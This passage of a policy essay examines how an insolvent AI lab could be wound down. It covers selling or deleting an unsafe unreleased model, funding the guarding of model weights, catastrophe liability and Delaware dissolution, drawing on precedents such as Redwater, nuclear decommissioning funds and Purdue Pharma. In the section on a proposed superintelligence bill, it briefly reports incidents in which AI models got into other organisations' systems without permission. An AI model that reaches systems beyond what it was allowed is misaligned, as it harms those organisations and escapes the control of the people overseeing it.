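Wu (2026), in *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk*, finds a similar loophole in defence contracting. Federal law prevents a contractor from transferring a government contract without consent, but courts make an exception for transfers "by operation of law", which include mergers and sales of whole businesses. Wu worries that owners can therefore sell a contractor and its contracts to whoever pays most, including a foreign buyer. Foreign-investment review still applies to these sales, so the danger from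 foreign buyers is smaller than Wu's concern suggests. An American buyer with weak security or too much debt would be harder to stop.

Wu blames much of the problem on private equity firms, which bought more than 1,500 defence contractors between 2000 and 2022, typically with borrowed money that the contractors then had to repay. The article examines three troubled companies: Intelsat, MD Helicopters and Constellis. They illustrate how debt and bad management can disrupt a defence supplier, but three cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

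Most of Wu's remedy would apply before a bankruptcy. Congress would reduce the tax deduction for interest on the riskiest debt, limit contractors' debt to twice their equity and make them report the ratio every quarter. Regulators would review debt-financed buyouts in advance. A new section 365(q) of the Bankruptcy Code would define defence contracts and set a clearer test for when a bankrupt contractor could keep them. To be released from the automatic stay, the government would have to prove an actual security risk rather than a hypothetical one. Congress would also close the loophole by requiring the government's consent when a takeover transferred a defence contract.

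Under the debt limit, the example lab, with $9 billion in cash and a business worth $22 billion, could have owed at most about $20.7 billion instead of $30 billion. A three-month sale would then have paid every creditor in full and left about $5.8 billion for shareholders. Creditors would have had no reason to demand the sale of the unsafe model, though shareholders might have. The limit would need to be checked after the lab borrowed as well as when it borrowed, because a company that spends $1.5 billion a month can use up its equity quickly.

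### What to do with the unreleased model

The example lab's administrator could sell the unreleased model to a rival with stronger safeguards, transfer it to a public body or withhold it from everyone. The table compares each choice with selling the model to the highest bidder for $2 billion, assuming the rest of the lab sells for $22 billion after three months.

| What happens to the model | Paid per dollar of unsecured debt | Who bears the lost value |
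|---|---|---|
| The highest bidder pays $2bn | 92.5 cents | Nobody, but the public faces the greatest danger |
| A safer rival pays $1.2bn | 88.5 cents | Creditors lose $0.8bn |
| A public body pays $2bn | 92.5 cents | Taxpayers pay $2bn |
| A public body pays nothing | 82.5 cents | Creditors lose $2bn |
| The administrator deletes it | 82.5 cents | Creditors lose $2bn |
| The administrator keeps it under guard and sets aside $500m | 80 cents | Creditors lose $2.5bn |

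Of the options that reduce the danger without using public money, selling to a rival costs creditors the least, but it depends on the rival keeping its promises. Even a careful rival might release the model sooner than planned if competition increased. The contract should therefore forbid release until independent testers approve the model, and forbid any resale without permission. It should also name a regulator that can enforce these terms, which would avoid the problem Walsh saw with a general duty to customers. A court-appointed safety ombudsman could examine the model and the bidders in about six weeks, the time Richards took. But Walsh was free to reject Richards' main recommendation, so a law for AI should allow the sale only if the judge finds that the buyer can control the model.

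A public body, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, might use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Paying the full $2 billion would be generous if the government could lawfully order the model deleted without compensation, as the old ruling on diseased cedar trees suggests it might.

Deletion is the safest choice if the administrator has found every copy of the model. It should be the default unless independent testers identify a specific defensive use and a public body can guard the model. Creditors would lose $2 billion, but if the rule existed before they lent the money, they would know that the lab could never sell an unsafe model and would ignore its value when deciding how much to lend.

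## Orphaned hazards and who pays for them

Some of what a failed company owns will have no buyer and may still be dangerous. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a machine that treated cancer with radioactive caesium. The clinic's licence required it to tell the national regulator, but it did not. Ownership of the clinic's contents was disputed, and demolition crews pulled down most of the building, leaving the treatment rooms derelict.

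According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), two people entered the ruins on 13 September 1987, removed the part of the machine that held the caesium and tried to dismantle it at home. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. A doctor recognised the symptoms of radiation exposure on 28 September, according to the agency's *Radiation sources*.

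The caesium, which came from a capsule about five centimetres wide, killed four people and caused radiation burns in 28. The authorities checked about 112,000 people, found 249 contaminated and demolished seven homes. More than 700 people worked on the response, which produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

The clinic had not gone bankrupt, and its licence made a physicist and a doctor jointly responsible for the machine. But the regulator relied on them to report any change, and state health departments handled inspections, some more seriously than others. A regulator responsible for a defunct AI lab's model weights should check where they are rather than wait for notice from people who may have left.

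### Whether an insolvent company can walk away

American law lets a bankruptcy trustee "abandon" property that is worth little or costs more than it brings in. The property usually goes back to the bankrupt company, which has no money to look after it.

Quanta Resources, which processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey, went bankrupt in 1981. It had about 470,000 gallons of oil in deteriorating containers, contaminated with PCBs, which can cause cancer. The trustee could not sell the New York site, so he abandoned it, removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million cleaning it up. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from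 identified hazards".

The court said in a footnote that this exception was narrow and limited to "imminent and identifiable harm". It also left open whether New York could recover its $2.5 million ahead of other creditors. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought a trustee should usually have to do no more than warn the authorities before abandoning a property, though he might make an exception for an extreme danger, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. He also argued that the states were trying to protect their budgets as well as the public. Lower courts have since often treated urgent clean-up costs as administrative expenses, which are paid before ordinary creditors' claims but generally not before a secured lender's claim on its collateral.

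The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), known as the Redwater case. Redwater Energy owned more than a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities in Alberta when it went bankrupt in 2015. It owed its lender about C$5.1 million, according to Blaney McMurtry's *David Ullmann comments on key Supreme Court ruling*. Its trustee wanted to sell the productive sites to repay creditors and disown the rest, which would have cost millions more to clean up than they were worth.

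The court ruled by five votes to two that the trustee could not do this. Plugging the wells and restoring the land were duties to the public and to neighbouring landowners, so they were not debts to be ranked among the creditors' claims. The trustee had to spend the money from selling Redwater's assets on the clean-up before paying any creditor, but it did not have to use its own money.

Suppose the example lab ran out of cash, its break-up raised $12 billion, and making its technology safe cost $3 billion. If an American court treated that cost as an administrative expense, only the $2 billion left after paying secured creditors might be available. Under the Redwater rule, the full $3 billion would be paid first and secured creditors would get $9 billion. But both rulings enforced safety laws that already existed. There appears to be no American law on what a lab must do with its weights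 when it closes, so a trustee might be free to abandon them.

### Alberta's orphan wells

The Redwater ruling cannot help when a bankrupt company has too little money for the clean-up. Long Run Exploration, another Alberta company, went into receivership in March 2025, and its receiver gave up control of the remaining sites 13 months later. The Alberta Energy Regulator's *AER Designates Long Run Exploration Ltd.'s Sites to Orphan Well Association* (2026) lists 4,031 wells among those sites. The sites went to the Orphan Well Association, an industry-funded body that cleans up sites whose owners have disappeared or cannot pay.

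By November 2026 the association had 7,328 wells to plug and another 9,258 sites to restore, according to HeadTopics' *Alberta proposes cleanup fund for new oil and gas wells*. It estimates the remaining cost at C$1.66 billion, and it also has C$330 million of government loans to repay. This year's levy on oil and gas companies is C$154.56 million. Each company's share depends on the estimated clean-up cost of its own sites, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator's *Orphan Energy Sites*. Covering both the clean-up and the loans would take nearly 13 years of levies at the current rate, even if no more wells were added.

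More orphan wells are likely. Yewchuk (2026), in *The Orphan Well Association Annual Report 2025/2026*, expects at least another C$350 million in costs in the near future. From 2002 to 2020, Alberta collected little security from companies to cover the cost of closing their sites. The regulator and the association now expect to raise the levy by 7% a year, which could clear the backlog by about 2038. Yewchuk doubts that an ageing industry will be willing or able to pay twice today's levy by then, and argues that the levy should work like insurance and collect money for future failures. The Pembina Institute's *All Alberta taxpayers bear the cost* puts the total liability for the province's conventional wells at C$36.6 billion.

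On 18 November 2026 Alberta's government introduced a bill that would make companies save for the cleanup of each new well. Osler's *Alberta's New Program Announcements Signal Continued Policy Change* (2026) explains that they would pay up to C$50,000 at the start and then equal annual amounts for up to ten years. These payments look realistic, since the association's average cost last year for plugging a well and restoring its site was C$56,500, although Yewchuk notes that the association had concentrated on cheaper wells. The money would stay with the well if it changed hands. It would not belong to the company or be available to its creditors, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill 42* (2026). But the requirement would apply only to wells drilled after 1 April 2027, so it would not cover existing wells.

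### How nuclear operators save for decommissioning

American nuclear operators have to set money aside for decommissioning while their reactors are still running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum for each reactor, using a formula based on its type and size and the costs of labour, energy and waste disposal. Operators usually keep the money in a trust outside their control and report on it every two years. In December 2022 these trusts held about $67 billion for operating reactors and $11.7 billion for those in decommissioning, according to the NRC.

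NRC staff acknowledge that the minimum covers most of the cost of decommissioning but is not an estimate of the full cost. An operator can get a more accurate figure by studying its own site. Shortfalls can also arise because the projected balances in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* include investment earnings that the trusts have not yet made. An operator can fill a gap with a guarantee from its parent company. The NRC reports that the owner of Peach Bottom Unit 1, a closed reactor in Pennsylvania, plans to cover any shortfall by adjusting a charge on utility customers.

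Operators sometimes spend decommissioning trust money on other things. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) describes four violations in 2023 and 2024, totalling $266,000. That is a tiny part of the money in the trusts, but the violations prompted a review of the NRC's oversight.

In Britain, the Nuclear Liabilities Fund pays to decommission eight power stations that EDF acquired when it bought British Energy. One of them, Hunterston B, passed to the state's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority in April 2026. EDF estimates the cost, and a public body reviews the estimates. The fund started with £260 million, and the company was supposed to add regular payments that would grow through investment. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Closing the circle*, the government, which guaranteed the fund when British Energy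 was restructured, has since put in more cash, and EDF also contributes.

The Nuclear Liabilities Fund had about £20.7 billion in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). About £16 billion of this is in the National Loans Fund, the government's account for borrowing and lending. The rest is mostly in a mixed portfolio that has grown by 6.9% a year over the past decade. Money in the government's account is safe from EDF's creditors, but the government has to repay it. If decommissioning costs rise faster than the fund grows, taxpayers pay the difference.

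A reactor usually runs for decades, which gives its decommissioning fund time to grow. An AI lab can train a dangerous model within a few years of its founding and fail soon afterwards, so it needs full financial cover much earlier.

### What an AI lab could leave behind

An AI lab's model weights may be on rented computers when the lab stops paying its bills. The cloud company might wipe the disks, or it might keep a backup for years without knowing that the files are dangerous. Escrow agents, government agencies and customers with specially trained versions may have copies too. Their contracts may require them to protect or delete these copies, but a lab that no longer exists cannot check whether they comply or sue them if they don't.

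An agent might also go on sending emails or making purchases after its developer has closed, if another company hosts the model and a customer has paid in advance. Somebody would need to stop the model and also cancel the agent's access to the customer's accounts, because a replacement model could otherwise use the same permissions.

A service can also outlast the people who maintain it. A hospital might keep running its own copy of a model for years while nobody updates the filters to block new ways of getting around them. Switching off the model might harm patients, so a closure plan should set a deadline for the hospital to move to another product and include money to pay someone to maintain the filters until then.

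### Storing or destroying the weights

Deletion is the cheapest way to deal with orphaned weights, and American regulators have required it before, though over the misuse of data rather than the danger of the models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, which ran a photo app, of misleading users about face recognition. The company had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent. Both companies settled, so these cases did not test whether a court would order deletion over a company's objections.

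It is hard to prove that no copy remains. If the lab has encrypted every copy, destroying the keys makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. This does not help if someone has already decrypted a copy or kept a key.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, even after retiring them, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the models' value to users and researchers, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. But the promise covers only the company's lifetime, so it might lapse just when the weights became orphaned.

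After a lab closes, victims may need one of its models as evidence, and investigators may want to find out why it caused harm. But the longer a model is kept, the more chances thieves have to steal it. If the risk of theft were 1% a year, the total risk would be about 18% over 20 years and 63% over a century. Newer models may make an old one less dangerous, but instructions for making a biological weapon could stay dangerous indefinitely.

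It makes sense to store released models offline and under guard for a fixed period, then delete them unless a court or regulator finds a reason to keep them. The example lab's unreleased model should still be deleted by default, because it has no users and a thief would gain more from it than from a released one.

### The cost of guarding the weights

Suppose guarding the example lab's weights costs $30 million a year in today's money. If *A* is the annual cost, *r* the investment return after inflation and *n* the number of years, the sum needed at the start is

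*S* = *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

At a 2% return, the most that American reactor operators can generally assume, 20 years of storage requires about $491 million. Permanent storage requires *A* / *r*, or $1.5 billion. At a 1% return, the $491 million would run out about two years early, and permanent storage would require $3 billion.

If the lab were sold as a working business after three months, setting aside $491 million would reduce unsecured creditors' recovery from 82.5 cents on the dollar to about 80. If it were broken up after the cash had run out, their recovery would fall from 10 cents to about 7.5. Paying for permanent storage would leave them with 75 cents in the sale or 2.5 cents in the break-up.

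The lab could cover the $491 million by buying a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay if the lab fails, or by paying into a trust fund. Or the government could charge the surviving labs a levy. The table assumes that the insurer charges 2% of the bond's value each year, the trust fund takes five years to fill and five other labs share the levy.

| | Annual cost before failure | If the lab fails after two years | Main weakness |
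|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | About $10m | The insurer pays $491m | The insurer may refuse to renew it as the lab gets weaker |
| Trust fund | About $94m | The fund has $190m and is $300m short | The lab may fail before the fund is full |
| Industry levy | Nothing | Each surviving lab pays $6m a year | Careful labs pay for careless ones, and some may fail too |

The best arrangement is probably a bond that covers the full amount from the start and shrinks as the trust fund grows. After two years, for instance, the bond would need to cover only $300 million. If the insurer refuses to renew the bond and the lab cannot find another, the insurer should have to pay into the trust. A levy could cover any remaining shortfall, but Alberta's backlog is a reason not to rely on a levy alone.

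The example lab has left this too late, because an insurer would be unlikely to sell a bond to a company with six months of cash unless the company handed over most of the money as collateral. The lab could still put $491 million into a trust now, but if it went bankrupt soon afterwards, creditors might ask a court to reverse the payment. A law like Alberta's bill could prevent that reversal by stating that the money does not belong to the lab.

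### When the damage exceeds what a lab can pay

A catastrophe could cost far more than guarding the weights. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion in damages, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, thinks many start-ups might go bankrupt, but that Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money if investors stayed calm.

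Trout used values of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. By November 2026, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including a credit line, which was more than seven times the $20 billion in Trout's test.

But $20 billion is small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) points out that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage and that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The COVID-19 figure is eight times Anthropic's market value. Anthropic could not raise even that value in cash, because its shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when it needed to sell new ones.

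The example lab could not pay even the $20 billion. If victims ranked equally with its other unsecured creditors, total unsecured claims would double to $40 billion. After a sale at three months, victims would receive about 41 cents on the dollar, or $8.25 billion, leaving them $11.75 billion short. A lab in this position also has less reason to prevent the largest disasters, since it can lose no more than it owns.

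Insurers could give labs a reason to be careful by inspecting them, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. Insurance can also make companies careless, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh that effect. Ordinary policies exclude losses from events such as war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the labs own together. A lab would not be allowed to rely only on an insurer it owned alone. Trout considers labs' inability to pay a smaller problem than the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, which insurance might also restrain.

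Friedman proposes making the other labs pay whatever the responsible lab cannot. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. A rival with a 40% share would owe $4.7 billion of the example lab's $11.75 billion shortfall, so it would have a strong reason to monitor that lab. Friedman would normally make the responsible lab use up its own money first, but might allow an exception if the lab's survival could prevent further harm.

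The suggested factors mostly measure a lab's size, so a lab that doubled its safety spending might pay no less. Alberta's oil companies have shared the cost of orphan wells for decades, but the number of these wells has kept growing. Each AI lab would have much more at stake than a typical oil company, but it would need access to its rivals' secrets to judge their safety. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that labs could agree on safety practices and outside audits.

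Even all the labs together could not pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which would probably reduce the value of every lab. The public would bear most of the cost, much as Japanese electricity customers did after Fukushima. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government insure what private companies cannot and charge labs a premium based on their risk. If a lab had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The example lab spends $18 billion a year, so it could have afforded this while it was financially healthy. A lower premium for safer labs would also have given it a reason to reduce the risk.

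## Dissolving the company

Once a failed lab has sold what it can and found someone to safeguard the rest, it can dissolve. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law would govern how they dissolve.

### Closing by choice

To dissolve a solvent Delaware company, a majority of the whole board must normally adopt a resolution, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must then approve it. The company files a certificate of dissolution, which the state accepts only if the company has paid its franchise tax. The example lab could skip the shareholders' vote, because Delaware lets a company dissolve under a bankruptcy plan that a judge has confirmed.

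The company continues to exist legally for three years after filing. It can sell property, pay debts and take part in lawsuits, but it can't carry on its old business. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can extend this period, and any lawsuit that starts during the period continues until it is resolved, even if the period ends first.

Directors must provide for creditors before shareholders receive anything. They can write their own plan, which must make reasonable provision for known claims and for unknown ones likely to arise within ten years, or they can ask the court to set the reserves. If they go to court, the company writes to all known claimants and advertises for others, giving them at least 60 days to respond. Anyone whose claim the company rejects has 120 days to sue. The court then sets a reserve for unknown claims likely to appear within five years, or up to ten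 if it chooses. It can also appoint a guardian to represent people who do not yet know they have a claim.

The court procedure is slower but protects shareholders better, since they can keep their payouts if nobody has sued by the end of the three years. If the directors wrote their own plan, a later claimant might still recover money from shareholders, though never more than each received.

These rules are poorly suited to a small chance of a disaster. If a stored model had a 1% chance of being stolen each year, almost half of the risk over 20 years would come after the first ten, the longest period the court could consider. The court might also decide that a theft within those ten years, with a probability of about 10%, was not "likely" and require no reserve.

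A dissolved company's insurance can still pay claims after the three-year wind-up period. Krafft-Murphy, a plastering contractor, dissolved in 1999, but people harmed by asbestos kept suing it. In 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a receiver could still be appointed for the company because it had unused insurance policies. People harmed by an AI lab might likewise collect long after the lab had closed, but only if it had bought a policy that covered their claims.

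### Companies with a mission

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This gives them more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation to close a profitable lab for safety reasons. The voting rules for dissolution are the same, though, and shareholders still receive whatever remains after the company pays its debts, unless its charter provides otherwise.

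At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could pass a resolution to dissolve the company and the founders could approve it, assuming the charter does not give other shareholders a separate vote. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the company's purpose, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

When a charity closes, federal tax rules require its remaining assets to go to another charitable purpose or to a government for public use, not to private owners. OpenAI's nonprofit parent held about 26% of the for-profit business after the October 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of two states allowed on conditions. If the business closed with $100 billion left after paying its debts, the parent would have to use its $26 billion for charity, while the other shareholders could use their $74 billion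 as they liked.

The rule on charitable assets protects money better than it protects the public from a dangerous model. A charity might still satisfy the rule if it sold its model weights to a careless company for a fair price and spent the proceeds on good causes.

### Closing by force

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter if the company abuses its powers, and the court can appoint a receiver to wind the company up. States routinely cancel the charters of companies that don't pay their taxes, but the companies can usually get their charters back by paying. States almost never revoke a charter to punish a large company.

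The best-known successful attempts to dissolve companies are old. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of the North River Sugar Refining Company for joining a trust that controlled most American sugar refining. The trust's owners reorganised in New Jersey as the American Sugar Refining Company, which controlled nearly all of the industry by 1892. In 1998 campaigners asked California's attorney general to revoke the charter of the oil company Unocal, and he refused within days.

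In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. Judge Joel Cohen dismissed the request for dissolution in 2022 because he found that the alleged misconduct had harmed the association and its members, rather than causing the kind of public harm that could justify a "corporate death penalty". A lab whose model had caused a disaster would fit that test better, but the attorney general would still have to explain why new directors or a court order restricting the lab would not be enough.

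### The superintelligence bill

The phrase appears again in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would have to pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the department had staff and rules. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

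Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises the "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the ban or the pause, but doesn't define it. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI superintelligence ban with corporate death penalty* reported that Sanders' office did not explain, before the full text came out, whether the government would liquidate a company's assets. Ganglani's (2026) blog post, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the maximum penalty as dissolution by a court. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets tied to violations.

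A company that lost its authorisation would still exist and could sell its other businesses to pay creditors, but forfeiture would put property out of most creditors' reach. Under ordinary federal forfeiture law, a lender with an existing claim over the property can usually protect that claim, but unsecured creditors generally can't.

Suppose the bill worked the same way, and the government took $8 billion of intellectual property from the example lab just before an immediate break-up. If secured lenders still recovered their $10 billion from other assets, unsecured creditors would get 15 cents on the dollar instead of 55. Shareholders would get nothing either way, so the owners of an insolvent lab would have little reason to fear the penalty.

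Executives would have more to fear, because certain decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Ganglani thinks researchers could in principle face prison too. Other employees would mainly lose their jobs. In a bankruptcy, only the first $17,150 of each person's unpaid wages would have priority.

The department's powers over the models would do more for safety than dissolving the company. It could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If a dangerous model were forfeited but not destroyed, the government would own it.

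A penalty this severe needs a clear trigger. The sponsors' definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Ganglani believes no current model qualifies, but a prosecutor could make a reasonable case against the best models of late 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people or help design biological weapons.

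Critics think this goes too far. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders' office has pointed to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems without permission. If such incidents were grounds for dissolution, the government could close three leading labs at once. The department would also have the power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. It would be safer to require that first and dissolve only labs that refused.

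The bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November may improve its chances slightly, but this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI, could veto it.

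### Arthur Andersen

A company can also collapse without any order to dissolve. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company whose fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstructing justice. Many clients began leaving because few companies wanted an auditor facing trial.

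A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The fine was only $500,000. When the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, Andersen had no business left to restore. The Court ruled that the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

Andersen had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, including 28,000 in the United States. The firm cut nearly all of those jobs, although many employees moved to its rivals, sometimes in whole teams and with their clients. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that nearly nine in ten of the former Andersen clients it traced had hired one of the four remaining large firms. Those four firms audited about 78% of American public companies, and the companies they audited accounted for 99% of all public companies'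 sales.

With only four large audit firms left, prosecutors had more reason to be lenient. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. Officials spared it a trial under an agreement in which it paid $456 million, partly because they feared the effects of losing another large auditor. Closing one frontier lab could similarly make the others harder to punish.

### Whether the danger disappears

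Dissolving a lab makes people safer only if its former staff add less risk elsewhere than the lab posed. Suppose the example lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster and five rivals have a 0.5% chance each, for a combined risk of about 3.5%. If the lab closes and its staff join the rivals, the combined risk falls only when the rivals' risks rise by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. If the lab's own risk had been 0.3%, the limit would be just 0.06 points, so closing a careful lab could easily increase the combined risk.

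These figures are invented, and the real effect would depend on who moved where. A safety engineer might make a rival less dangerous, while a researcher who had helped build the unreleased model might make it more dangerous. Deleting the weights would still give software companies time to repair the weaknesses the model could exploit. If a rival needed nine months to rebuild it, they would have that long to make the repairs.

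### Purdue Pharma

Another approach is to dissolve the company but keep its business and most of its staff under new duties. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in September 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over its role in the opioid epidemic. It pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2020. To leave more money for state and local efforts against addiction, the Justice Department agreed to give up most of a $2 billion forfeiture if Purdue became a company with a public purpose.

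The Supreme Court rejected Purdue's first bankruptcy plan 5–4 in 2024. The plan would have shielded Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it, even though the Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy. In November 2025, Judge Sean Lane approved a new plan that shields them only from lawsuits by people who consent. Under this plan, the family gives up the company and pays up to about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and Purdue pays around $900 million.

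The plan turns Purdue's business over to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which keeps making opioids as well as medicines for addiction and overdose. A court order restricts how it markets opioids, and an outside monitor checks that it complies. Purdue expected to complete the handover in spring 2026, so by December there were at most a few months of Knoa's operations to judge.

A successor company like Purdue Pharma's would suit an AI lab with useful services and a bad safety record, because it could keep the lab's customers and engineers. But Purdue could keep selling its drugs during more than six years in bankruptcy. A lab with six months of cash would need the new company's charter, directors and restrictions ready before the lab failed.

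### What can bind after the end

Confidentiality agreements can outlast a company, but someone has to be able to enforce them. Once the example lab's three years were over, there might be no one left to sue a former researcher who published its methods. The lab should therefore transfer its right to sue to whoever guards the weights. For the most dangerous knowledge, a law that applies to everyone would be stronger than a contract. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who holds it, and the duty continues after a person leaves their employer.

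Someone must also take over the company's records. When a bankrupt hospital can't afford to keep its patients' files, the Bankruptcy Code requires the trustee to advertise for a year so that patients can claim them. The trustee must then offer any unclaimed files to federal agencies before destroying them. No similar rule appears to cover an AI lab's test results and incident reports, which victims or other labs might need.

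Limits on successors work best when written into an enforceable settlement or a statute. In 1998 a settlement between tobacco companies and 46 American states closed the industry's research council and its lobbying institute. It also required the companies to put internal documents online, and it set conditions for any trade association they formed later.

California bans non-compete agreements but makes an exception for owners who sell their business, so an AI lab's founders could make a binding promise not to start a similar lab when they sell their shares. Such a promise would not bind most employees, so restrictions on the unsafe model should apply to anyone who builds or runs it.

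The custodian of the weights should have its own legal duty to protect them, which a regulator could enforce. Delaware could also refuse to dissolve a lab until a regulator confirmed that these arrangements were in place, just as it now refuses until the company has paid its franchise tax. Congress would have to set the same condition nationally to stop labs from avoiding it by incorporating in another state.

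### Closing the example lab

The table assumes that the example lab has sold its working business for $22 billion after three months, without the unreleased model.

| Step, in order | Proof required |
|---|---|
| Delete the unreleased model and destroy its keys | Independent testers account for every copy on the inventory and fail to open a backup |
| Move customers and agents to the buyer and shut down the rest | The old systems receive no requests for 30 days, and customers confirm that old agents have lost access to their accounts |
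| Give the custodian one copy of each released model | The custodian opens each file, and everyone else except the buyer certifies that they have deleted theirs |
| Put $491 million into the storage trust | The trustee confirms receipt, and a court order keeps the money from creditors |
| Transfer the records and the right to enforce confidentiality | The custodian finds a random sample of records within a day |
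| Pay secured creditors in full and unsecured creditors 75 cents on the dollar, keeping $1 billion for late and disputed claims | The court approves the accounts |
| Settle the remaining claims and pay out what is left, up to another 5 cents | The court approves the final accounts |
| File the certificate of dissolution | The state has a tax receipt and the regulator's written consent |

If a copy of the unreleased model is missing, the lab should not dissolve. Keeping the shell company open for another year with a few lawyers and investigators might cost $10 million, or a twentieth of a cent per dollar of unsecured debt, and someone would still have the right to sue whoever had the copy.
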